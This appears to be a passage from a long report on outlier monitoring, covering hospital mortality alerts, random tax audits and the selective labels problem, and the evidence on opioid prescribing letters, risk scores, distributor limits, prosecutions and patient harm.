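Investigators should also check what the adjustment has removed. The pancreatic cancer audit adjusts one-year survival for whether patients received treatment aimed at the disease, as well as for age, stage and other illnesses. Hospitals strongly influence who gets that treatment. If a hospital fails to treat people who would have benefited, the adjustment lowers its expected survival and can hide the failure.

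### When a good explanation does not cancel the flag

HQIP asks the lead clinician to identify any data errors or give a justifiable explanation, but only a data error can cancel an alarm. If the data are accurate, the audit team confirms the alarm and publishes the explanation with it. A hospital that takes the hardest cases therefore remains a confirmed outlier, even if it has a good explanation. An audit team that doubts its own analysis should discuss this with the CQC.

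This matters because a flag can have consequences, although HQIP's *What are outliers?* describes it as "a starting point for investigation rather than a definitive judgement". The *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27* lists the "breadth and depth of clinical audit outliers" among the measures NHS England uses to score hospital trusts, which each run one or more hospitals. The accompanying manual describes an automated process that averages each trust's scores, from 1 (best) to 4, and assigns the trust to one of four segments. The segments help determine how closely officials watch a trust and whether they consider using enforcement powers. The segments also feed into public league tables.

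Any one measure has a small effect on a trust's average score. If a trust has 30 scored measures, moving from the best score to the worst on one of them adds 0.1 to the average, and the boundary between the second and third segments is 2.34. Regional officials can consider the trust's explanation when they decide how to respond, but by then the flag has affected the score.

The cancer audits also treat good and bad results differently. They write to hospitals more than three standard deviations better than average and encourage them to share their methods, but Parry and colleagues set out no data check for them like the one for poor performers. The audits could therefore congratulate a hospital that fails to record some of its deaths. If only bad results prompt a search for errors, most of the corrections will make hospitals look better.

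### Alerts that found real problems

England's hospital mortality alerts show that a deviation-based monitor can expose serious failures. Since 2007, a team at Imperial College London has run cumulative sum charts for 122 diagnoses and procedures at every general hospital trust. Its alerts soon triggered the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust. The investigation found severe failings in emergency care and led to a series of inquiries, ending with a public inquiry under Sir Robert Francis.

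One success does not show how often the alerts are right. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, counted 860 alerts up to October 2016. The team had sent 654 of them to trusts, holding back those with fewer than five expected deaths and those that repeated a recent alert. Cecil and colleagues then read the CQC's files on 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013. The CQC had asked the trusts to investigate 154 of these, and the trusts had reached the following conclusions:

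| Trust's finding | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in care | 51 | 33% |
| Problems in care and in coding | 55 | 36% |
| Problems in coding only | 22 | 14% |
| Unusual case mix only | 3 | 2% |
| No improvement needed | 17 | 11% |
| No review, or no cause stated | 6 | 4% |

Coding is the recording of patients' diagnoses and treatments in the hospital's data. Trusts found something to improve in their care after 69% of the alerts, and after 25% they thought failings might have affected patients' outcomes.

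Case mix alone explained very few of the hospital alerts, but it seems to have explained most of the flags among family doctors in the Shipman pilot. The hospital charts compare patients who are much more alike, because each chart follows one diagnosis or procedure and allows for other illnesses, emergency admission and deprivation. But the classification had no category for trusts that found both higher-risk patients and poor care, so case mix may have contributed to more than the 2% of alerts attributed to it alone.

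Trusts with two or more alerts for the same condition within a year were less likely to report problems in care than those with single alerts (52% compared with 75%). They were more likely to blame case mix or see no need for improvement (22% compared with 10%), although that difference could be chance. The evidence is limited because only 27 cases involved repeated alerts, but unmeasured case mix would produce this pattern. This is a reason for caution about the "persistent outlier" category that HQIP describes, which covers trusts with alarms on the same measure in both the latest four quarters and the four before.

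### What happened to death rates afterwards

*Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* followed 172 alerts at 93 trusts. The risk of death, relative to the risk predicted from the patients' condition, rose by about 5% a month in the year before an alert. It fell by 61% over the next nine months and reached the expected level within 18 months.

The timing makes it hard to credit the alerts with this improvement. In the three months ending with the alert, the average trust had 3.77 deaths a month in the affected group, compared with 1.99 expected, an excess of 89%. In the following three months the excess was 29%. The team typically took about three months to detect the signal and write to the trust, so about two-thirds of the excess had gone by the time the letter arrived.

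Some trusts may have noticed the rise and acted before the letter came. Chance is another explanation, because trusts flagged after a run of bad months, like doctors with an extreme year, tend to be less extreme afterwards. The threshold gave each chart a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year. With 135 trusts and 122 charts each, that makes about 16 false alarms a year, or 49 over the study, which is 19% of the system's 255 alerts. The true share may be higher, because the calculation assumes that every trust has the same underlying death rate. The study also left out repeat alerts during the follow-up, which were more likely to reflect lasting problems.

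Revisions to the data do not explain the fall. Most trusts that received alerts for heart attacks or sepsis appear to have revised some of their data afterwards, but the revisions increased the relative risk by 1% to 5%.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Death rates can't show whether a particular patient received poor care, so someone has to read the files. To separate unusual care from wrong care, the reviewer needs a record of what the doctor did, why, and what happened to the patient. Suppose two doctors each prescribe a patient 200 milligrams of morphine equivalent a day. One has noted the patient's spinal injury, the treatments that failed and the small dose increases, and the patient can now walk to the shops. The other has noted only "back pain", and the patient has twice been to the emergency room with an overdose. A monitor that uses only prescription data will give both doctors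 the same score because their prescriptions are identical.

The reason should come from notes the doctor made at the time, since it is easy to think of a good reason after receiving a letter. The patient's outcome is not enough on its own, because patients can die after excellent care and survive reckless care. When the notes are missing, as they often were in the West Sussex inquiry, the reviewer should record the case as unresolved, not cleared.

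The reviewer also has to know the specialty. A family doctor might consider 200 milligrams alarming in any patient, while a pain specialist would know when it is reasonable. But specialists can share a bad habit, and in a small field the reviewer may be the doctor's friend or rival. So it is safer to pair a specialist with someone from outside the institution, and to give both a written standard that does not depend on what the specialty usually does.

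### How a flag can bias the reviewer

A reviewer who knows a monitor has flagged a file expects to find something wrong in it. Cecil and colleagues warn of hindsight bias in the trusts' reviews, which followed no common method. They also cite earlier research in which reviewers judged about 5% of all deaths in English hospitals potentially avoidable and found such deaths at every hospital they sampled.

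That figure shows how little a fault in a flagged hospital may mean. The trusts reviewed a median of 24 patients per alert. If 5% of deaths are avoidable everywhere, the chance of finding at least one among 24 ordinary deaths is

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%.

The trusts were also looking for any care that could be improved, which is much easier to find than an avoidable death. Northern Devon's trust, for example, reviewed every death named in one alert and found none preventable, but still concluded that care could have been better. Trusts found problems in care after 69% of alerts, so this figure is only weak evidence that the alerts had picked out the right hospitals.

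Institutions may also feel pressure to produce a finding. Trusts reported no problem in care for 48 alerts, yet drew up action plans after 28 of them. In 17 of those 28 cases they had found coding problems to fix, but in the other 11 they had blamed case mix or seen no need for improvement. Some of those plans may already have been under way for other reasons.

Reviewers can also be biased towards clearing a flag. A reviewer who has cleared 50 doctors because they look after patients in nursing homes may clear the 51st after a glance.

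Mixing flagged and unflagged files, without telling the reviewers which are which, is a good remedy for both biases. If they find faults in 12 of 24 flagged files and 11 of 24 unflagged ones, the monitor has not detected unusually bad care. Adding a few files that other experts have already judged clearly bad tests whether the reviewers are paying attention. Removing the doctor's name protects against favoritism, but reviewers who receive only flagged files still know that every file is suspect.

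### Checking the actors who were not flagged

An institution that investigates only flagged actors can work out the precision of its flags but not how much misconduct it misses. It also can't tell whether misconduct is more common among flagged actors than among the rest. Computer scientists call this the *selective labels problem*, because the monitor's flags determine which cases anyone examines.

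Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 10,000 doctors and investigators find misconduct by 30 of them. To estimate how many offenders the monitor missed, the investigators check 500 of the other 9,900 doctors at random and find five, or 1%. That suggests there are about 99 offenders among the unflagged doctors, so the monitor caught 30 out of about 129. The estimate is rough, because five cases in 500 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 2.3%, or between 32 and 230 missed offenders. If the random check had found misconduct by 30% of the unflagged doctors, flagging would have been no better than choosing doctors at random.

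Random checks are inconclusive when misconduct is extremely rare. If investigators examine 500 doctors and find no offenders, they can be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 0.6%. That limit would help with billing fraud but would be almost useless in a search for one murderer among 27,000 family doctors.

A monitor is easier to test when somebody already inspects everyone. The CQC once ranked hospital trusts by a score that combined 150 indicators. Researchers compared these scores with the results of 103 inspections and found that the scores did not predict which trusts would do badly. Averaging so many indicators may have hidden problems in single departments, which inspectors can see directly.

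### Random audits of taxpayers

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, uses both deviation-based monitoring and random audits. One of its models learns how the lines of an individual tax return usually relate to one another and selects returns that may be wrong. Another gives each line of a corporation's return a risk score. Both learn from current returns without using the results of past audits.

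The agency judges its selections by the *no-change rate*, the share of audits that leave the tax return unchanged. This roughly measures false alarms, but it covers only the returns the agency chose to audit. It also looks too high at first, because audits that find nothing tend to finish sooner.

The agency's inspector general (TIGTA) examined these models in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). The IRS could show staff savings, since it had moved 14 people from sorting returns to auditing them, but it had no process for checking whether the models chose better returns than the old methods did. TIGTA recommended using audit results to monitor and refine the models, and the IRS agreed, subject to staffing and new government guidance.

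The National Research Program's random audits check nearly every line of a return. The first round covered about 47,000 returns for 2001, according to *Tax Administration*, a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office. Recent samples are much smaller. FedScoop reports a sample of about 1,500 for the year after the 2019 filing season. In a purely random sample of that size, a group making up 1% of taxpayers would contribute only about 15 audits, far too few to measure how the monitor treats it.

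The IRS has also begun using AI to choose the research sample. A sample can favor risky returns without biasing the estimate, as long as every return has a known chance of selection. A return with a 1 in 1,000 chance then counts as 1,000 returns in the estimate. If the model gives some returns no chance at all, the IRS can't learn anything about them from the sample.

Even a thorough random audit misses some errors. The IRS statistically corrects for what its auditors fail to detect, and GAO reports that this correction raises the estimate of tax that individuals underreported in 2014–2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. A monitor's true miss rate can therefore be well above the rate measured by random audits.

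### What random audits revealed about selection

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used nearly 72,000 random audits to study how the IRS chooses whom to audit. The study estimated race from taxpayers' names and neighborhoods because the IRS does not record it. Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. The main program for auditing these claimants predicts who has claimed too much in credits. It does not compare taxpayers with their peers, but anyone testing it faces the same selective labels problem.

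Black claimants were more likely to face an audit than others who had underreported similar amounts of tax. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing returns to audit. Selecting returns for overclaimed credits produced higher audit rates for Black claimants than for other claimants, but selecting them for total underreported tax produced lower rates.

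The people who underreported the most had hidden so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and most of them were not Black. Only part of their error was an overclaimed credit, so a program that targeted overclaimed credits gave them low priority. Black claimants' returns more often appeared to break the rules on claiming children, which is the kind of error such a program finds.

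The program's audits targeted overclaimed credits and found them, so they would have seemed successful. Only the random audits showed how much the program missed by concentrating on one kind of error. Looking for all underreported tax would have detected more of it, but each audit would have cost more.

### False alarms in each specialty

An institution should also calculate false-alarm rates separately for each kind of legitimate work. The overall rate can be low even when the rate for a small group is very high, as it was for the specialists in the invented population of 10,000 doctors.

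The institution can estimate these rates before it sends any letters. It can ask professional bodies to help find hospice doctors, nursing-home doctors and pain specialists whose work independent reviewers have already judged sound, then run the monitor on their records. If the monitor flags six out of ten hospice doctors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, but even the lower figure would be a good reason to change the peer groups. Testing 50 different doctors would provide much more information than running the monitor on the same ten for five years, because each doctor sees much the same kinds of patients every year.

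### Learning from cleared cases

When an investigation clears someone, the institution can prevent the same false alarm by adding the explanation to the baseline. For example, if nursing-home residents explained one doctor's high death rate, the monitor should count such residents for every doctor. It can then still signal if the cleared doctor's patients begin to die more often than expected. This is safer than putting the doctor on a list of exceptions, because an honest doctor can later become dishonest.

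Corrections to the data also have to be applied to the baseline. When the cancer audits find that bad data caused an alarm, they remove the hospital from their charts but do not recalculate the national average. This is usually harmless for a single error. If one of 130 equally large hospitals wrongly reported a death rate of 20% when the true rate was 10%, the average would be less than a tenth of a percentage point too high. If 40 hospitals made the same mistake, the average would be about three points too high, and a hospital with accurate data and poor care could look normal.

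A monitor that learns only from its own investigations can become worse. Suppose misconduct is equally common in two specialties, but investigators have examined 500 doctors in one and 20 in the other. They will probably have found many more offenders in the first, and a model that labels everyone else honest will learn to flag more doctors there. Random audits in both specialties would correct this. Wrongful clearances are harder to notice, because they train the monitor to ignore the pattern it should have caught. The institution can look for them by having a second reviewer check a random sample of cleared files without knowing the first reviewer's verdict.

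## Opioid prescribing: what follows when a doctor is called an outlier

The mildest consequence of a flag is a letter, which can reach a doctor before anyone has investigated. Harsher measures can cut off a pharmacy's supply, end a doctor's career or lead to prison. Any of these consequences can also affect patients, who may lose a drug they need or be spared one that would have harmed them.

### Two Medicare letter trials

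In 2014 CMS tested whether a letter would change the behavior of the most extreme prescribers of Schedule II drugs. It had identified 1,525 people who prescribed, on average, 406% more of these drugs than comparable colleagues. CMS sent a random half of them a letter that included a chart of the gap but threatened no penalty, and sent the rest nothing.

Over the next 90 days, the 758 surviving members of the control group averaged 461 Schedule II prescriptions each, counted as 30-day supplies. Sacarny, Yokum and colleagues (2016), in *Medicare Letters To Curb Overprescribing Of Controlled Substances Had No Detectable Effect*, estimated that the letters raised this number by 3.5 (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 13.4). The trial therefore all but ruled out a reduction of more than 1.4%. No effect appeared after 180 days either.

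Nobody knows how far prescribing should have fallen, because CMS did not adjust for the patients' conditions. Sacarny and colleagues argue that such extreme figures probably reflect inappropriate prescribing, and point out that 21% of the group had already been under investigation for fraud or abuse. The 21% figure is weaker support than it seems, because an investigation is not a finding of guilt and investigators often pick their targets by similar comparisons.

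The next trial, on quetiapine, had a different result. Doctors often give this antipsychotic to people with dementia to calm agitation, although studies have linked such drugs to falls, strokes and death. CMS chose 5,055 primary care doctors, roughly the top 5% of prescribers, and sent warning letters to a random half. Quetiapine prescribing fell by about 11% over the first nine months. It fell most for patients whose diagnoses did not justify the drug under medical guidelines, but it also fell somewhat for patients whose diagnoses did.

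Harnisch, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes*, followed these doctors' dementia patients until the end of 2018. Those living in the community received 15% less quetiapine than the control doctors' patients, and those in nursing homes received 7% less. The letters had no detectable effect on hospital stays in either group, or on thinking and agitation in the nursing homes, where staff recorded both. The results don't rule out small harms, such as a rise of up to 0.8 percentage points in the share of nursing-home patients with agitated behavior. The study also provides little evidence about people with serious mental illness, who often benefit greatly from antipsychotics.

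| | Schedule II trial | Quetiapine trial |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | About the top 0.3% of prescribers | About the top 5% of primary care prescribers |
| Letters to each | One | Three |
| Message | Far above your peers | Far above your peers and under review by Medicare |
| Follow-up | 90 days, extended to 180 | More than three years |

Poor addresses do not explain the first result. The post office returned 131 of the 760 letters, and CMS sent them again. Even if none of those arrived the second time, the trial would still rule out a reduction of more than about 1.7% among the other recipients.

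The threat of a review and the repeated letters are more plausible reasons for the difference. The drugs also differ, and a doctor who wants to reduce a long-term opioid dose usually has to do it slowly because the patient may suffer withdrawal. The most extreme opioid prescribers may also include many doctors who see no reason to change because their patients are exceptional, and some who sell prescriptions and won't be deterred by a chart. The trials can't show which of these reasons mattered because CMS changed so much between them.

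Other trials of peer comparison have also had mixed results. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review, found that peer comparison changed doctors' behavior in four of seven studies.

### Letters about a death

A letter can instead tell a doctor about a patient's death. The medical examiner in San Diego County wrote to clinicians who had prescribed opioids or similar drugs to someone who later died of an overdose. In a trial of 826 clinicians, those who received letters cut the amount of opioids they prescribed by 9.7% more than the control group in the first three months. The difference was still 7.1% at four to twelve months (Doctor, Stewart and colleagues, 2023, *Effect of Prescriber Notifications of Patient's Fatal Overdose on Opioid Prescribing*).

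Most of the fall in prescribing would have happened without the letters. The average weekly amount per prescriber, in milligrams of morphine equivalent, fell from about 329 to 142 in the control group and to 132 in the letter group. Without a control group, the medical examiner could have credited the letters with a 60% reduction.

A pain specialist receives one of these letters only if a patient dies, not because of a comparison with other doctors. But a doctor with many high-risk patients will lose more of them even with excellent care. At four to twelve months, the letters had reduced the number of patients starting opioids but not the number of high-dose prescriptions. Doctors may have found it easier to refuse a new patient than to change an existing patient's treatment.

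### Australia's letters and palliative care

In June 2018 Australia's chief medical officer wrote to family doctors in the top 20% of opioid prescribers. The Australian Department of Health's *Opioid Prescribing Practices Project* (2021) compared 4,679 of them with 1,178 similar doctors who received no letter. Prescribing fell by 4% relative to the control group, according to Palliative Care Australia's *Reform in opioid regulation*. The department put the total reduction at 90,450 prescriptions in a year, or about 19 per doctor, according to AusDoc's *GP prescribing fall shows opioid warning letters worked, says health dept*.

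The department had left out drugs listed specifically for palliative care when it calculated the rates. This was sensible but incomplete, because a doctor can also prescribe morphine to a dying patient under its ordinary listing. In *Australia's Chief Medical Officer responds*, published by the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, the chief medical officer acknowledged that it had not been possible to identify every family doctor who worked in palliative care, ran a pain practice or treated many cancer patients.

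Most doctors who received the letters faced no further action. A few with very high prescribing rates might have to explain themselves in an interview, a health department spokeswoman said in newsGP's *GPs critical of 'intimidating, unpleasant' warning*. Some doctors changed their work anyway. One told HelloCare that he had stopped prescribing opioids to palliative patients and reduced his palliative work in homes for older people (*Doctors cut back on palliative care following opioid crackdown*). newsGP's *GPs pulling back from palliative care* reports that the college's former president had warned the department that the letters were more likely to reach doctors in palliative care, aged care and rural hospitals.

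One doctor's account can't show how many patients went without pain relief, and neither can the department's trial, because it measured prescriptions. By that measure, a dying patient who no longer receives morphine and a patient with back pain who avoids addiction both count as successes.

### Prescription databases and risk scores

Monitoring also reaches patients directly. Most US states run a prescription drug monitoring program, a database in which pharmacies record every controlled drug they dispense, along with the dose, the prescriber, the pharmacy and the patient. Doctors and pharmacists can look up a patient before they prescribe or dispense, and law enforcement agencies can use the data too. The programs were originally meant to identify people who get drugs from several doctors who don't know about one another.

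NarxCare, a commercial program made by Bamboo Health, turns these records into scores. Its Overdose Risk Score runs from 0 to 999 and estimates a patient's risk of dying from an accidental overdose. According to the company's published description, the score is based on a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted risk factors. These include the patient's opioid doses over time and the number of prescribers and pharmacies.

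Cancer can raise a patient's opioid dose and the number of prescribers and pharmacies they use. A patient might get opioids from a surgeon, an oncologist, a palliative care doctor and a family doctor in the same year, and fill the prescriptions at the hospital pharmacy, near home and at a third pharmacy when the second is out of stock. The database then shows four prescribers, three pharmacies and a rising dose, as it might for someone who deceives doctors to get drugs. It contains no diagnosis to distinguish the two. A patient who sees a different specialist for each of several painful illnesses can be mistaken for a deceptive one in the same way.

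The records can also mislead in less predictable ways. In 2021 *Wired* reported on a Michigan woman with severe pain from endometriosis whose doctor dropped her as a patient, citing her NarxCare score. She later learned that the database had listed her dogs' controlled drugs under her name.

### How well do the scores work?

NarxCare's maker trained the model on more than 5,000 people who had died of overdoses and 500,000 who had not. The maker reports a precision of 0.75, meaning that three-quarters of the patients the model marks as high-risk have the outcome it is meant to predict.

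That figure would not hold at an ordinary clinic. If the maker measured it on data like the training data, in which about one person in 100 had died, a high-risk mark raises the odds of death from about 1:100 to 3:1, a factor of 300. At a clinic where one patient in 2,000 dies of an overdose, the same factor gives odds of 300 to 2,000, so only about 13% of the high-risk marks would be correct. The marked patients would still be at much greater risk than average, but a pharmacist who refused them all would mostly be refusing people who were not going to die of an overdose.

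In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the score from the published description. They tested several kinds of model using California's prescription database and a national set of insurance claims. The models' precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with 0.75 is not a fair test of NarxCare. The database did not record overdoses, so the California models predicted who would start treatment for opioid addiction instead. Only about 1% of patients did, and low precision is normal for an outcome that rare. The results do show that outsiders cannot reproduce or check the score from the published description alone.

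McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, found three public studies of how well the NarxCare score predicts opioid-related harm, all on limited groups of patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score was predictive to some extent, about as much as simple warning signs. Nobody had tested whether NarxCare helped patients, though 44 of the 54 US monitoring programs reportedly used it. Its maker said in marketing that the score was meant only to raise awareness, but recommended specific actions for each range of scores in its user guides.

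The US Veterans Health Administration has tested its own tool, STORM, more thoroughly. STORM estimates a veteran's risk of an overdose or suicide-related event. Its developers evaluated it on more than 1.1 million patients, nearly everyone who had an opioid prescription from the agency in 2010. STORM has access to medical records and shows possible ways to reduce each patient's risk. The patients with the highest scores get a case review.

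The agency evaluated this use of the tool in a randomized rollout. Patients covered by the expanded review program had about 22% lower odds of dying over the following four months, though serious opioid-related events did not detectably fall. Because the program included extra attention, the lower death rate supports the program as a whole and doesn't validate the score alone. STORM predicts less accurately for women, older veterans and veterans who aren't white. But a mistaken score leads to a review of the patient's care, which is much less dangerous than a refused prescription.

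### Limits on what pharmacies can order

A pharmacy can't fill a valid prescription if its supplier refuses to deliver the drug. Federal rules require wholesale distributors to report suspicious orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), including orders of unusual size or frequency and orders that depart substantially from a normal pattern. An honest pharmacy's order can therefore count as suspicious under these rules just because it is unusual. In 2017 a federal appeals court confirmed that a distributor must not ship such an order unless it first investigates and resolves the suspicion.

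The distributors had good reason to become strict. States and local governments accused the three largest of shipping huge quantities of opioids to pharmacies with obvious problems, and in 2022 the companies finalized a settlement worth up to $21 billion. It requires them to set a limit on each drug family for each pharmacy, and to block and report orders above that limit. They may not tell a pharmacy what its limits are or how they calculate them, because a dishonest pharmacy could then keep its orders just below the limits.

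This secrecy also makes it hard for an honest pharmacy to plan. Suppose a pharmacy that normally buys 10,000 opioid tablets a month has a limit of 15,000. It begins to supply a hospice and needs 18,000. The distributor sees an 80% increase and blocks the order. The pharmacist can send documents and ask for a higher limit, but a hospice patient may die before the distributor decides. A pain clinic causes a similar jump at nearby pharmacies, and many prescriptions from one doctor can be a further warning sign.

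In March 2023 the *New York Times* reported that pharmacists around the country had lost access to controlled drugs, including drugs for anxiety and attention disorders. The report doesn't show how many of the blocked orders were for legitimate patients. The DEA has said that it sets no numerical limits on what pharmacies may order. Distributors set the limits, and they risk enormous liability if a limit is too high but little if it is too low.

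One monitor's response can also trigger another's alarm. A patient whose usual pharmacy has run out has to try others, and each additional pharmacy that dispenses an opioid can raise the patient's risk score. If one of them is far from the patient's home, the distance may look suspicious too.

### What US prosecutors look for and have to prove

US agencies use prescribing data to choose whom to investigate. When the Justice Department created a data unit for opioid cases in 2017, Attorney General Jeff Sessions said it could identify the doctors who wrote the most opioid prescriptions and count how many of a doctor's patients died within 60 days of receiving one. A hospice doctor could rank high on both measures because most of their patients are near death.

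A criminal conviction requires much more than an unusual prescribing figure. Federal law forbids distributing controlled drugs without authorization. A prescription is authorized if a practitioner issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice. Until 2022, some courts let juries convict doctors whose prescribing fell outside accepted practice, even if the doctors sincerely believed they were treating patients properly.

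The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Ruan v. United States* (2022). Once a doctor produces evidence that they were authorized to prescribe, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the doctor knew the prescriptions were unauthorized or intended them to be. A doctor who makes an honest mistake about what medicine allows is therefore not guilty of this crime. A jury can still infer knowledge from circumstances, and the more unreasonable the doctor's claimed belief, the easier it is to infer that the doctor didn't hold it.

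Peer comparison can help a prosecution only if it is evidence of the doctor's state of mind. If a doctor's doses are ten times those of other pain specialists with similar patients, a jury may doubt that the doctor thought the doses were normal.

An appeals court threw out all the convictions of one doctor in the case, Shakeel Kahn, who had practiced in Arizona and Wyoming, and ordered a new trial. Another court threw out some convictions of the other doctor, Xiulu Ruan, a pain specialist in Alabama, but upheld others.

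The ruling concerns criminal cases. A medical board can suspend a license and the DEA can revoke permission to prescribe controlled drugs without proving a crime, and either decision can close a pain practice.

### Unusual prescribers, guilty and innocent

Florida's experience shows that a list of extreme prescribers can include real wrongdoers. In 2010, 98 of the 100 US doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone directly from their offices were in Florida, where storefront clinics sold opioids to people who had often traveled from other states. The state made pain clinics register, police and federal agents raided many of them, and a 2011 law stopped most doctors from dispensing these drugs themselves. The rate of deaths involving oxycodone fell by 52% between 2010 and 2012. Other changes may have contributed, such as a harder-to-crush version of the best-known oxycodone tablet, but such a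 steep fall is strong evidence that the crackdown saved lives.

In other cases, the decisive evidence showed what the doctor knew. In 2015 a Los Angeles jury convicted Hsiu-Ying Tseng of murdering three patients who had died of overdoses. Coroners and police had repeatedly told her that patients had died, but she kept prescribing in the same way.

The recent case of Joan Rubinger, a nurse practitioner who treated well-known athletes for pain, began with a flagged patient rather than a ranking of prescribers. Goodman, Mustian and Pells (2026), in *Key takeaways about pain specialist to star athletes*, report that an emergency room doctor told a football player's wife she had been flagged for receiving too much pain medication. She learned that Rubinger had put her name on 23 oxycodone prescriptions meant for her husband, and she complained to the DEA.

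The DEA alleges that Rubinger gave clients a price list, made them pay before she issued a prescription and coached them on avoiding attention from pharmacies. It revoked her permission to prescribe controlled drugs in July 2026. She had already agreed to pay $1.4 million to settle a civil case, without admitting wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged her with a crime.

The number of pills alone would have been much weaker evidence of wrongdoing. *She was a pain specialist to top athletes* (2026), a longer article by the same reporters, reports that the authorities counted 260,000 over four years. That is about 178 a day, which an honest pain practice could reach with 60 patients who each took three a day. A practice of that size would not explain the alleged price list or the prescriptions in someone else's name.

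Investigations can also end a practice without a conviction. Federal agents searched the home and clinic of Forest Tennant, a California pain specialist, in 2017. He treated people with rare and severe pain, many of whom came from other states and took very high doses. The search warrant cited the distances and doses as grounds for suspicion, along with payments from an opioid manufacturer. Tennant denied wrongdoing and closed the clinic in 2018 without having been charged. In Michigan, agents raided the pain specialist Lesly Pompy in 2016, and a federal jury acquitted him of every charge more than six years later, in January 2023. The acquittal doesn't prove that all his prescribing was sound.

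### The study of 725 doctors

Goldenbaum, Christopher and colleagues (2008), in *Physicians Charged with Opioid-Analgesic Prescribing Offenses*, searched court records, medical board files and news reports from 1998 to 2006. They found 725 doctors who had faced criminal charges or administrative proceedings over opioid prescribing, about one in 954 practicing US doctors. Only 3.5% were pain specialists, while 39.3% were in general or family practice. Goldenbaum and colleagues concluded that there was little objective basis for thinking that the authorities had singled out pain specialists.

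The 3.5% is hard to interpret on its own because few doctors are pain specialists. Over the nine years, about 1 in every 1,000 doctors of all kinds faced a case, compared with 2.3 in every 1,000 pain specialists and 3.3 in every 1,000 family doctors. Pain specialists faced cases at roughly twice the average rate, but this doesn't show unfair treatment, because they also prescribe far more opioids than most doctors. A rate per patient on opioids would be more informative, but the study did not calculate one.

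Even the rate of 2.3 is uncertain, because nobody had a good count of pain specialists. The American Medical Association listed only 135, while specialty boards had issued more than 3,000 certificates. Goldenbaum and colleagues extrapolated from a survey in Ohio to reach 9,371, which included doctors who counted as pain specialists only because they described themselves that way. If the total were 3,000, the rate would be about 8 per 1,000, more than twice the rate for family doctors. That figure would be too high, since some of the accused specialists had no certificate, but the conclusion still depends heavily on the estimated number of specialists.

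The study also can't show how many doctors the authorities investigated without bringing a case. The DEA alone opened an average of 658 criminal and complaint investigations a year from 2003 to 2006, and no comparable figures existed for states and medical boards. A pain specialist who closed a clinic during an investigation, as Tennant later did, would not appear among the 725 unless charges followed.

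The study also cannot show how many of the accused were innocent. About 91% of the doctors prosecuted in criminal court pleaded guilty or no contest, or were convicted at trial on at least one count. But these cases came long before *Ruan*, and some juries at that time could convict without deciding whether the doctor had known that the prescriptions were improper.

Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, had funded other work at the bioethics center that ran the study, and several members of the team had financial ties to opioid makers. These companies stood to gain if doctors felt safe prescribing. The center's partners included the associations of state attorneys general and medical boards, which had an interest in showing that their members acted fairly.

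### Doctors who turn patients away

Doctors can respond to a small risk of prosecution by avoiding the patients who might create it. In a study published in 2019, researchers called 194 primary care clinics in Michigan on behalf of an invented patient who took opioids for chronic pain. Staff at 79 of the clinics (41%) said their clinicians would not prescribe opioids to the patient.

The calls don't establish why clinics refused. Some may have thought long-term opioids were bad medicine, and others may have lacked time for a complicated patient. But monitoring gives doctors an incentive to refuse, because the patient would raise their prescribing figures. As more doctors refuse, patients concentrate at the few practices that still accept them, which makes those practices stand out even more. The same concentration would occur if patients were choosing a corrupt clinic.

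Patients can suffer serious harm when their treatment stops. A study of nearly 1.4 million US veterans, published in 2020, found that those who stopped opioids were more likely to die from an overdose or suicide than those who continued. The risk was 1.7 times as high among those treated for up to 30 days and 6.8 times as high among those treated for more than 400 days. In another large study, published in 2021, patients on stable high doses had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 person-years after a dose reduction, compared with 5.5 without one.

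Neither study assigned patients at random. Doctors may stop or reduce opioids because a patient is already misusing them or seems suicidal, which would make stopping look more dangerous than it is. Statistical adjustments only partly correct for this. Both studies are still a good reason to avoid sudden changes. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that abrupt withdrawal had led to serious harm, including suicide.

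In May 2021, Lags Medical Centers, a large chain of California pain clinics, closed after the state suspended payments to many of its sites, citing potential harm to patients. About 20,000 patients, many of them dependent on opioids, had to look for another doctor. Five years later, doctors and advocates were still reporting that opioid rules left some people with chronic pain untreated (Olinger, 2026, *Pain patients caught in the crossfire of US opioid policies, experts say*).

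### The harm that monitoring is meant to prevent

The harm from overprescribing is also large. The US death rate from opioid overdoses more than quadrupled between 1999 and 2014, and prescription drugs accounted for much of the early rise. In the San Diego letter trial, a prescribed opioid was the primary cause of 56% of the deaths. Addiction from careless prescribing is as real an injury as untreated pain, and pills from a corrupt clinic can also kill people who were never its patients.

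Illegal fentanyl has replaced prescription drugs as the main cause of overdose death. Of the 106,699 Americans who died of drug overdoses in 2021, about 70,600 had taken synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, and about 16,700 had taken prescription opioids, with some having taken both. Reducing prescriptions therefore addresses a smaller share of the problem than in 2010, and a patient who loses a prescriber may now turn to a much more dangerous illegal supply.

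No study has counted both the deaths that prescription monitoring has prevented and the deaths it has caused. The evidence is strongest for closing clinics that openly sold drugs and for reducing the number of people who start opioids unnecessarily. It is much weaker for pressing doctors to cut the doses of people who have taken opioids for years, and the signs of harm are clearest among these patients.

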